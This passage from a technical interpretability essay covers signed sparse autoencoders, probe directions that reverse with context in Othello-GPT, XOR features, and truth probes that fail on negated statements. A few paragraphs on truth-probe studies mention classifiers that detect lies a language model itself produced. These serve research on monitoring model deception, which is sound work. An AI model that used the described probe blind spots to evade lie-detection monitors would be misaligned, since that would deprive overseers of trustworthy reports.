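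AbsTopK did make training more repeatable. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia from different seeds and matched their latents. The average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.87 for AbsTopK and 0.81 for TopK. The sets of latents active on a token also overlapped more across runs, at 0.63 for AbsTopK and 0.40 for TopK. This helps anyone who wants to carry labels over from one SAE to another.

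Signed latents eventually reached a lower error than TopK on Pythia (0.148) with an encoder that refines its output over five steps. This encoder needs an additional matrix that connects the latents to each other. For 4,096 latents, a full matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the original encoder and decoder have 6.3 million combined. The improvement therefore doesn't show that signed latents are better at equal size.

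AbsTopK also did poorly in experiments by Wieciech and colleagues. On the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents and about 64 active per token, it explained 66.6% of the variance. A Gated SAE, whose latents can't be negative, explained 71.1%. It had roughly half as many parameters because its encoder reuses the decoder directions. The two SAEs also select latents differently, so this result is weaker evidence about signs than the direct comparison with TopK.

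Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their results disagree with the original results. Their SAEs had about five times as many latents as dimensions, compared with 16 times in the original, and k was about a twentieth of the number of dimensions instead of a tenth. Until someone varies these settings one at a time, the claim that AbsTopK reconstructs activations better holds only for the original set-up.

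### The Sign-Aware Gated SAE

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE (Wieciech et al., May 2026) is a signed SAE in which the number of active latents can vary between tokens. It builds on Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how large its output is.

For each latent, the SAE subtracts a constant vector b from the activation vector and projects the result onto the latent's decoder direction, giving a number t. A gate rescales and shifts t, then compares the result with learned upper and lower thresholds. The latent's output is positive if the result is above the upper threshold, negative if it is below the lower one, and zero in between. For example, if the thresholds are 0.5 and −0.5 and there is no rescaling or shift, the latent turns t = 2, 0.3 and −2 into 2, 0 and −2. An SAE with an L1 penalty effectively subtracts the threshold from active values, so it would output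 1.5, 0 and −1.5.

The case for this design rests partly on counting parameters. Let p be the fraction of features that belong to exactly opposite pairs. An ordinary SAE needs N latents for N features, while a signed one needs N(1 − p/2). With d-dimensional activations, an ordinary latent has about d parameters and a signed one has about three more, so the signed SAE is smaller if

(1 − p/2)(d + 3) < d, which means p > 6/(d + 3).

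(The last line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has 2 instead of 6, but the earlier steps give 6.) For d = 2,048, the threshold is 0.29%, but the savings just above it are tiny. If 1% of 10,000 features belong to pairs, the signed SAE needs 9,950 latents and saves 0.35% of the parameters.

No one knows the true value of p. Wieciech and colleagues instead measured the share of latents that were active often enough on both sides to calibrate each side separately. This share ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the model, the SAE's width and whether the SAE was trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream. But it depends heavily on the type of SAE. On Pythia-1B's MLP outputs, the share was 28% for a Sign-Aware SAE with 16,384 latents and 100% for an AbsTopK SAE of the same width. Both SAEs learned from the same activations, so neither figure is a reliable estimate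 of how many features in the network come in pairs.

The main experiment tested whether 16,384 signed latents could match a Gated SAE with 32,768, at about 64 active latents per token. It covered the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual streams of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The signed SAE explained 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points more variance on the two MLP outputs, and 0.8 and 0.7 points less on the two attention outputs. On the residual streams, both SAEs explained almost the same amount of variance.

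These results may support merging less strongly than they seem to, because most of the larger SAE's latents were dead, meaning that they were never active, in some of the tests. On Pythia's MLP outputs, 74% were dead, which left about 8,600 in use, while nearly all of the 16,384 signed latents were in use. The signed SAE's advantage may therefore come from having almost twice as many working latents rather than from joining opposites.

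The signed SAE also collapsed in one setting. With 32,768 latents on SmolLM3's residual stream, it explained about 0% of the variance at 64 active latents, while every other SAE explained at least 99%. The collapse began within a few steps of the thresholds becoming trainable. In follow-up runs, it happened 12 times out of 12, however long the warm-up before that point. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents during training seems to prevent the collapse, as all 48 full-length runs with resets were stable. However, those runs used the smaller width, so there is less evidence that the fix works at full width.

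### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

Wieciech and colleagues tested whether the two sides of a signed latent have opposite meanings by auditing 150 latents that were active on both sides. Two language models read 12 passages from each side, without labels or activation values, then described each side and classified the relation between them. Of the 135 latents with a consensus classification, only 2 had coherent opposites. One contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plurals.

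The judges called the two sides unrelated for 64% of latents, almost the same as for sides taken from two random latents (65%). The share was similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and for pairs of Gated latents with nearly opposite directions (63%). The judges recognised all four of the clear opposites included as a test, but they could at least partly interpret both sides for only 36% of latents. They also saw no relation in a quarter of the control items, in which both sets of passages came from the same side. The true share of unrelated sides may therefore be below 64%, but the audit provides no evidence that the two sides of a signed latent are related more often than chance.

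Many of the same latents passed a steering test. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a large positive value and then to a large negative one, and recorded how each change shifted the log-probability of every next token. They scored each latent by the correlation between the two sets of shifts, with the sign reversed, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. The Sign-Aware latents averaged 0.83. Steering the same distance both ways along random directions gave scores between −0.35 and −0.49, because both changes damaged the predictions in similar ways.

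Adding and subtracting a latent's direction can therefore have opposite effects on the output even if the latent's two sides have unrelated meanings. On the French-and-chess axis, adding the direction would make French words more likely and chess words less likely, and subtracting it would do the reverse. A high score is evidence that the model responds to the direction, but both a bipolar axis and two unrelated features can produce a high score.

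Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a pair of Gated latents does not act as one axis, because the pairs they tested scored between −0.38 and −0.71. That conclusion probably doesn't hold for closely matched pairs, because if two decoder directions are exactly opposite, raising the second latent is the same intervention as making a signed latent negative. The low scores suggest that the pairs in this test were only loosely opposite, unlike the dense pairs in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

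An SAE will join unrelated features because the error from joining them depends on the angle between their directions, not on their meanings. Suppose that two equally common features never occur together, and that the cosine c between their directions is zero or negative. Wieciech and colleagues show that the best single direction then misses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This is zero for exact opposites, 5% when c = −0.9 and half when the directions are perpendicular.

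The loss is greater when both features are present. Suppose French and chess have directions with a cosine of −0.9, and a French chess column contains them at strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. Two one-sided latents can rebuild the combined vector exactly, but one signed latent along the best direction misses about half of the vector's squared length, and would miss all of it if the strengths were equal.

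### Antonyms in Gemma Scope

Researchers studying Gemma Scope SAEs used the latents' automatic labels to choose 20 pairs with opposite meanings from each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. On average, the cosines between the paired latents were close to those between random latents. The researchers also searched for the latents with the most nearly opposite decoder directions, and the labels of these latents were usually unrelated. In layer 10, for example, a latent labelled as sports injuries and one labelled as celestial bodies had a cosine of −0.96.

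The finding about opposite directions depends on the labels being right. The most closely opposed latents in Gemma Scope tend to be dense, and automatic labels for dense latents can change completely depending on which passages are used to generate them. The label "sports injuries" may therefore describe a handful of top-activating passages rather than the latent itself.

The finding about antonyms is also compatible with a bipolar axis in the network. Suppose the "happy" latent has direction e + v and the "sad" latent has direction e − v, where e represents emotion in general and v represents pleasantness. If e and v are perpendicular and equally long, the two latents have a cosine of 0, even though the network uses both signs of v. Subtracting the "sad" direction from the "happy" direction removes e and leaves 2v.

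A small steering experiment in the same study is consistent with this. The researchers asked the model "How are you?" and had GPT-4o judge 20 answers for each kind of steering. Subtracting the "happy" direction produced 2 sad answers, adding the "sad" direction produced 8, and doing both produced 12. With so few answers, the difference between 8 and 12 could easily be chance.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates descriptions of latents from their decoder directions, also reversed some of those directions. The description "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". These are selected examples, but it is not surprising that the new descriptions aren't opposites of the originals. A one-sided SAE adds only positive multiples of its decoder directions, so training gives the negative directions no particular meaning.

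### What a one-sided dictionary can't settle

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that latents can look very different even when the network has just one signed axis. Let the activations be x = av, where v has length 1 and a can be positive or negative. Choose any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle θ between 0° and 90°, and define

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u,  d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u.

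The proof uses a TopK SAE with four latents, whose decoder directions are d₊, d₋, −d₊ and −d₋. When a is positive, the first two latents each output a/(2 cos θ). Their u components cancel, and the sum is exactly av. When a is negative, the other two latents reconstruct av in the same way. The reconstruction is perfect for every θ, so infinitely many SAEs fit the data equally well.

At θ = 60°, the latent with direction d₊ is active only when a is positive, and the latent with direction −d₋ is active only when a is negative. The cosine similarity between these directions is +0.5. A researcher comparing the two latents would find that they have opposite meanings without having opposite directions, as in the Gemma Scope study. An L1 penalty would favour an antipodal pair, because the outputs here add up to |a|/cos θ, compared with |a| for the antipodal pair. TopK training favours neither arrangement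 as long as the SAE has active latents to spare.

A one-sided SAE can also miss one end of an axis. Bal found this in a toy model with known features, where the two features in each of five antipodal pairs shared one latent. The latent was never active for one of the two features, so zeroing it had no effect on that feature, but steering along its direction changed the feature strongly. A search that ignored the sign of the cosine would count both features as recovered.

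If a one-sided SAE has two latents that point in nearly opposite directions, that is good evidence that activations vary in both directions along a line, but the absence of such a pair is weak evidence that they don't. A better test is to collect examples of both extremes and of the neutral middle, then project their activations directly onto a candidate direction.

### When to merge

A researcher can merge two opposite latents without changing the SAE. If the latents have decoder directions d and −d and outputs z₁ and z₂, together they contribute (z₁ − z₂)d to the reconstruction, so the researcher can report z₁ − z₂ as one signed value. This lets the researcher decide on each pair separately and reverse a mistake. If an SAE already has signed latents, the researcher can use the same checks to decide whether a latent should have one label or two.

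The first check is to label the passages for each sign separately, without telling the labeller that the two sets belong together, because a labeller who expects an opposite may invent one. A second person or model can then judge whether the two labels describe one quantity, with labels from random latents mixed in as a control.

The researcher should next steer in both directions, preferably on neutral text. If the effects are not opposite, the researcher should keep the latents separate. If they are opposite, the researcher should also check that each effect matches its label. For example, subtracting the pressure direction from the model's activations on neutral text should produce descriptions of low pressure, not just fewer mentions of high pressure.

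The third check is whether the two sides ever need to be active together. The researcher can count the tokens on which both latents are active, but this can miss exact opposites, because the network has already subtracted one from the other before the SAE receives the activations. The researcher should therefore also write texts that contain both themes, such as a French chess column, and see whether the readings fall towards zero. A signed latent can't show by itself that both themes are present, because it outputs only one number.

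Steering can give opposite effects in all three of the cases below, so the decision depends on the other two checks.

| What the two ends represent | Separate labels | Both at once? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity, such as pressure | Opposites | Impossible | Merge |
| A quantity and its absence | One clear, one vague | Impossible | Merge and name the quantity |
| Unrelated features, such as French and chess | Unrelated | Possible | Keep apart |

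The second row covers pairs like the one Dorrell predicts for a quantity that is zero on 40% of tokens. Some pairs of unrelated features never occur together. A signed latent can store such a pair with little loss, but it still needs a label for each feature.

Anyone training a signed SAE from scratch should also compare it with a one-sided SAE that has the same number of parameters and the same average number of active latents. The parameter count should include any extra encoder matrices, and the comparison should report the number of dead latents. A second one-sided SAE with twice as many latents would show whether any advantage of the signed SAE comes only from having more rays to choose from. Current results don't justify using signed latents by default for labelling features. Signed latents are more attractive when dictionary size or repeatability matters most, provided that each sign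 keeps its own label until the pair has passed the checks.

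## Probing a property whose direction reverses: the Othello case

Even when the two ends of a direction represent true opposites, which end represents which value may depend on the context. A linear probe trained on a mix of these contexts can fail even though the network represents the property almost perfectly. The clearest example is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

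In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. One move can recolour discs far away, so working out the colours on the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

### Linear probes fail on black and white

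In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from only the sequence of squares played, without being given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

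To test whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units were wrong on as few as 1.7%.

The linear probes did worse than these figures suggest. On average, about 34 of the 64 squares (53%) are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half the occupied squares, or about 27% of all squares. Linear probes on an untrained network had almost exactly this error rate (26.7% to 28.9%). On the trained network, they were therefore probably good at finding empty squares but only a little better than chance at telling black from white. Nonlinear probes were still wrong on at least 25% of squares in the untrained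 network, so their greater power alone doesn't explain their success on the trained one.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly and showed that it uses this representation. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output showed a changed disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

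### Linear probes succeed on "mine" and "yours"

Individual neurons gave the first sign of a different explanation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes neurons that were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the reverse colours on even-numbered moves. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so on both players' turns the neuron was detecting the opponent's disc on D1 and the mover's own disc on E2.

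Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's positions when its output was flipped, though less well in the corners. The two probes' directions for "black rather than white" were nearly opposite.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg therefore relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" otherwise (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across layers.

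| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old ones. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by adding a square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 without an intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that interventions along linear board directions in the same kind of network also changed the predicted moves, but only at certain layers.

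The interventions based on black and white labels worked almost as well as those based on "mine" and "yours". So a successful intervention is good evidence that a network uses the information a probe has found, but not that the network uses the probe's labels.

The "empty" label uses opposite signs in a simpler way. Attention heads in the first layer record which squares the players have used, and the direction they write for "played" has an average cosine of −0.86 with the probe's "empty" direction. The network therefore seems to store one quantity for each square, with negative values meaning "empty".

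### Why the difference of means vanishes

A short calculation shows why the colour labels failed. Let y be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The product s·y is then +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose that the network stores this product along a direction v of length 1:

h = s·y·v + noise.

Let p be the share of positions with s = +1, and suppose that s is independent of y. Black discs have a projection of +1 in a share p of positions and −1 in the rest, so their mean activation vector is (2p − 1)v. The mean for white discs is −(2p − 1)v. The difference of means is therefore

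2(2p − 1)v.

If Black is always to move, p = 1 and the difference is 2v. In Othello, the players alternate, so p is close to 0.5 and the difference is close to zero. A probe trained on such data has no consistent direction to learn, however much data it gets. Relabelling replaces y with s·y, which makes the difference 2v for every value of p.

A probe trained only on positions with Black to move does learn v. If the noise along v is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe's AUROC is 0.998 on those positions and 0.002 on positions with White to move. If A is its AUROC in the first context, its AUROC on a mixture is

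(1 − p) + (2p − 1)A.

The probe's overall accuracy is exactly 0.5 for an even mixture of the two contexts. When 90% of positions come from the first context, it is about 0.90, which most researchers would consider good. But this single figure doesn't show that the probe is wrong on almost all of the remaining 10%.

The formula for h raises a problem, because it implies that nonlinear probes should have failed too. At p = 0.5, a projection of +1 is equally likely for a black disc and a white one, so no function of that number can recover the colour. The nonlinear probes must also have read whose turn it was. Suppose that the network stores the turn along a second direction u, perpendicular to v:

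h = s·y·v + s·u + noise.

Without noise, the projections (a, b) onto v and u are (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) for black discs and (−1, +1) or (+1, −1) for white discs. These points are the corners of a square, with each colour on one diagonal, so no straight line separates the colours. But the product ab is +1 for black and −1 for white, and a ReLU layer can compute it as (|a + b| − |a − b|)/2, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes learned something like this.

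It would also explain why interventions with the colour probe worked. To increase the product, gradient descent has to increase a when b is positive and decrease it when b is negative. It therefore moves the activations in the right direction along v on either player's turn, even though the researchers never supplied the labels "mine" and "yours".

### Testing for a reversal

When a linear probe fails, the network may not represent the property, or it may represent it with a sign that depends on something the labels leave out. The second explanation becomes more likely if a nonlinear probe succeeds on the same activations. That nonlinear probe should fail on an untrained network, as it did for Othello, because otherwise it may be computing the property itself.

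The most direct test for a reversal is to fit a separate linear probe in each context and compare the probes' directions. A cosine near −1 indicates a reversal. Researchers should also report each probe's AUROC in every context. In a context the probe wasn't trained on, an AUROC near 0 also points to a reversal, whereas a value near 0.5 means the probe no longer distinguishes the classes.

Natural contexts to try include whose turn it is, who is speaking and whose point of view a text describes. The relabelled probe needs a new baseline, because relative labels can be easier to guess. In Othello, for example, the player who has just moved has always gained at least two discs, the one placed and at least one captured. Trying many labels also increases the chance of a lucky match. With ten yes-or-no context variables, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which of them reverse the label. A researcher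 should therefore have a reason for trying each candidate and confirm the best one on new data, preferably with an intervention as well.

There is no neutral way to choose the labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force, with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear if the label is "distance" and linear if the label is "squared distance", the quantity in Newton's law.

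### A separate feature for the combination

A probe can also reverse even when the network has a consistent direction for the label, if the network also stores a separate feature for the combination of label and context. This is called an *XOR* (exclusive or) feature, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. In Othello, "yours" is the XOR of "the disc is black" and "Black is to move". "Mine" is the opposite of "yours", so one direction represents both.

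Suppose that a direction w, perpendicular to v and u, carries the label with the same sign in both contexts. If α is the strength of the label and β the strength of the combination, then

h = α·y·w + β·s·y·v + s·u + noise.

A difference-of-means probe trained only where s = +1 learns the direction αw + βv. It includes the combination feature because the label and the combination are identical as long as the context stays the same. Where s = −1, the difference of means is along αw − βv. The cosine between these two directions is

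(α² − β²)/(α² + β²).

The table shows how well a probe trained in one context works in the other. With the same noise as before, equal in every direction, and α² + β² = 1, the AUROC in the training context is always 0.998.

| Ratio of α to β | Cosine between the contexts' probes | AUROC in the other context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 2 | −0.6 | 0.04 |
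| 0 : 1 | −1 | 0.002 |

The network has a stable direction for the label, w, although a researcher might conclude otherwise from the AUROC of 0.04 at a ratio of 1 : 2. Training on equal numbers of examples from both contexts would find w, because the combination cancels out and the difference of means becomes 2αw. In Othello, linear probes trained on both players' turns were little better than chance at colour, so α must be small. The nearly opposite directions of the two single-player probes also fit the last row of the table. Training on both contexts did work for the opposite-day prompt of Lampinen and colleagues, but the resulting direction still reversed in role-play, so balancing one context variable doesn't prevent another from reversing the direction.

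Language models seem to contain XOR features even for combinations with no obvious use. In one experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a researcher put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. A probe that combines separate features for "Alice" and "not" can get three of the four cases right, for 75% accuracy. After the researcher shuffled the model's weights, the probes did no better than 75%, so the combination feature isn't a chance product of a high-dimensional space.

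Another researcher got a weaker result using a different model and the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the name and for the sentiment were each over 90% accurate, but a probe for their combination reached at most 75%, which separate features alone could explain. Models may therefore represent only some combinations.

A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" statements, probably because combinations tend to be weaker than the features that form them. If they were equally strong, probes would usually fall to chance whenever the context changed. In the LLaMA experiment, "Alice" and "not" were among the first three directions of greatest variance in the activations, while their combination appeared only from the sixth onwards. Transfer was worse between affirmative and negated statements, where the context changes what a statement means.

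Two main explanations could account for such features. A network may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Or the network may store combinations because later layers sometimes need them. For example, a combination with "not" could help a model work out what a negated sentence implies. Both explanations could be true, and the probe results alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

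### Relative labels in language models

Language models also use relative labels, most clearly in tasks about other people's beliefs. In a standard test, a character sees an object in one place and looks away while someone moves it. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answers when asked where the character will expect the object to be. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads from one version of a story into another and measured how the answer changed. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, signals whether the character's belief differs from the current state of the world. A later group retrieves the location.

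"Differs from the world" is an XOR feature, since it combines where the character thinks the object is with where it really is, and it is also a bipolar axis. Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between the model's activations on false-belief and true-belief stories. Subtracting this difference on false-belief stories shifted the later heads' attention from the old location to the current one, and adding it on true-belief stories shifted their attention the other way. The signal seems to encode "old" or "current" rather than a particular place. If each place were the old location as often as the current one, a probe for "the character thinks it is in the box" would find nothing along this direction, just as a probe for black discs finds nothing along "mine".

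The same heads also respond when a photograph is out of date, and when a Python variable holds a copy of a list that has since changed. Directions taken from the photograph stories moved the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than directions taken from the belief stories (23.2 versus 20.9 on the logit scale). But on photograph stories, directions from code had 23% of the effect of the photograph directions, so the representation is only partly shared. The experiments used just three story templates and one code template.

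Models can also keep separate representations for different points of view. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which linear probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B could read both what a story's main character believes and what an all-knowing reader would believe. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports the same for LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video and text. According to the survey, the representation of the all-knowing view is fairly stable, but representations of other people's beliefs are sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording. Averaging results over many wordings could therefore hide failures on some of them.

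Emotions in conversation are a closer parallel to "mine" and "yours". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, and uses the same two whether the speaker is the user or the assistant. A probe trained to detect an angry user during the user's turns may therefore detect an angry assistant during the assistant's turns. Its AUROC for the user's anger on those turns would then be near 0.5 if the two parties' emotions were unrelated, and below 0.5 if the assistant usually stayed calm with angry users. Labelling each emotion as the current speaker's or the other speaker's would avoid the problem.

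A direction can also reverse from one turn of a conversation to the next. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The factuality scores of answers about consciousness swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. The scores changed much less after science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction, which suggests the role matters more than the topic. In separate experiments, adding the same direction to the activations sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. Researchers who steer with a direction therefore also need to test its effect in each context.

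## Training truth probes on affirmative and negated statements

A truth probe can reverse for the same reason as a probe for black discs. Here the context is the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative ("The city of Paris is in France") or negated ("The city of Paris is not in France"). A probe trained only on affirmative statements may rank false negated statements above true ones.

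Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, presented evidence that a classifier can predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this classifier and an unsupervised method on LLaMA 30B (the model is named in a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*) and concluded that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, note that the failure persisted when the training data included negated statements.

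Four statements are enough to show how this can happen.

| Statement | Is it true? | Is the city in the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

The two properties are identical for affirmative statements and opposite for negated ones. A probe that learns whether the city is in the country has an AUROC of 1 on the first two rows and 0 on the last two. A more sophisticated training method can't prevent this, because the affirmative statements contain no information about which property the researcher wants.

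### Directions for statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined this problem in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used templates to write simple statements that placed cities in countries, translated Spanish words or compared two numbers. They also wrote versions of the city and translation statements with "not", and phrased the comparisons as both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". They mostly read the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement. In an earlier experiment, swapping the activations around this position between a true and a false statement had changed whether the model called the statement true.

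They plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite to the direction for their negated versions. A few layers later the two directions were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they pointed the same way. Statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, statements grouped by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

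The number comparisons show that a truth direction can reverse even when no statement contains the word "not". If a model has a direction for whether the first number is larger than the second, that direction separates true from false in both the "larger than" and the "smaller than" statements, but with opposite signs.

Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns with two features. One, such as truth itself, correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The other correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. Their example is "close association", which holds between "Paris" and "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not". If only the association varies strongly, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets. If only truth does, they separate in the same direction, and if both do, the angle between the directions is somewhere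 in between.

Text probability is a related confounder. The truth of the affirmative city statements correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned them, but the correlation for the negated versions was −0.63. For translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. The sign changes because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. To check whether truth probes merely detect probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual passages. These probes were accurate on the affirmative translations but worse than chance on statements whose truth and probability are negatively correlated. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

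Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the affirmative ones in the training data raised the probes' average accuracy on the other datasets, mainly by improving accuracy on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also raised average accuracy. This second gain is more informative because the other datasets are nothing like number comparisons, so the probes can't have improved just by learning how to handle a particular word. The added statements seem to have removed a feature that had been mixed into the probe's direction.

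The gain didn't always carry over to interventions. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the model's activations on false Spanish translations and measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it was about true statements. With difference-of-means probes in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated cities to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" to "larger than" lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising. The test used only affirmative statements, so it doesn't show which direction works better on negated ones, where the choice of training data should matter most.

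### A model with two truth directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, put the two features into a simple formula. The activation vector for a statement is approximately

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the mean activation vector for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

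The coefficient of t_P is the product τp, which is +1 if the statement is true once any "not" is removed and −1 otherwise. "Paris is not in France" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τp = +1, the same value as for "Paris is in France". The direction therefore doesn't record whether a statement is negated. The product is an XOR feature, like the combination of disc colour and player in Othello.

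As with other XOR features, a difference-of-means probe trained in one context learns a mixture of the two directions, which for affirmative statements is t_G + t_P. A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from the topic mean, so its score is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

The sign depends only on which vector is longer. The table gives results for perpendicular t_G and t_P, with t_G of length 1. False statements get the same scores as true ones, but with the opposite sign. The AUROCs assume normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

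| Length of t_P | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A longer t_P helps the probe separate true from false affirmative statements but makes it worse on negated ones. A researcher who chooses a layer by its AUROC on affirmative statements may therefore choose the layer where the reversal on negated statements is strongest.

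Balanced training data cancel t_P, as they do any combination feature, but the numbers of affirmative and negated statements must be fairly equal. If s is the share of affirmative statements, the probe's direction is t_G + (2s − 1)t_P, by the same calculation as for the mixture of players in Othello. With t_P of length 2 and 75% affirmative statements, a true negated statement scores 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the probe is still inverted on negated statements. The score is positive only when the affirmative share is below 62.5%. Adding a few negated statements may therefore have little effect, which is one possible reason the failure reported by Levinstein and Herrmann persisted. However, their classifiers were not difference-of-means probes, and other training methods may tolerate more imbalance.

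According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the two directions appear in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. A classifier trained on simple affirmative and negated statements distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy. In scenarios where the model itself had produced a lie, the classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) repeats the analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four versions of each fact, one for each combination of truth and polarity. The difference of means gives one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Their sum is proportional to t_G, and their difference is proportional to t_P. In layer 14, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. t_G scored 0.954 on the same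 negated statements.

The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G, which puts this layer between the first two rows of the table. Vicidomini also took pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, mixed both polarities, and found the direction along which the sentences in a pair differ most. Consistent with this estimate, its cosine was 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. A method that looks for the strongest contrast between true and false statements, as some unsupervised probes do, could therefore find t_P instead of t_G.

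The general direction, t_G, may itself be a combination of other features, as Bürger acknowledges in a reply to a reader of *Truth is Universal*. If one of those features changes sign in, say, French text, t_G could fail there just as t_G + t_P fails on negated statements. Bürger notes that t_G still worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final tokens, but agrees that it needs to be tested on many more kinds of text.

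### How the balance changes between layers

The lengths of t_G and t_P can vary from layer to layer, and most early studies looked at only one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on 1,116 affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones.

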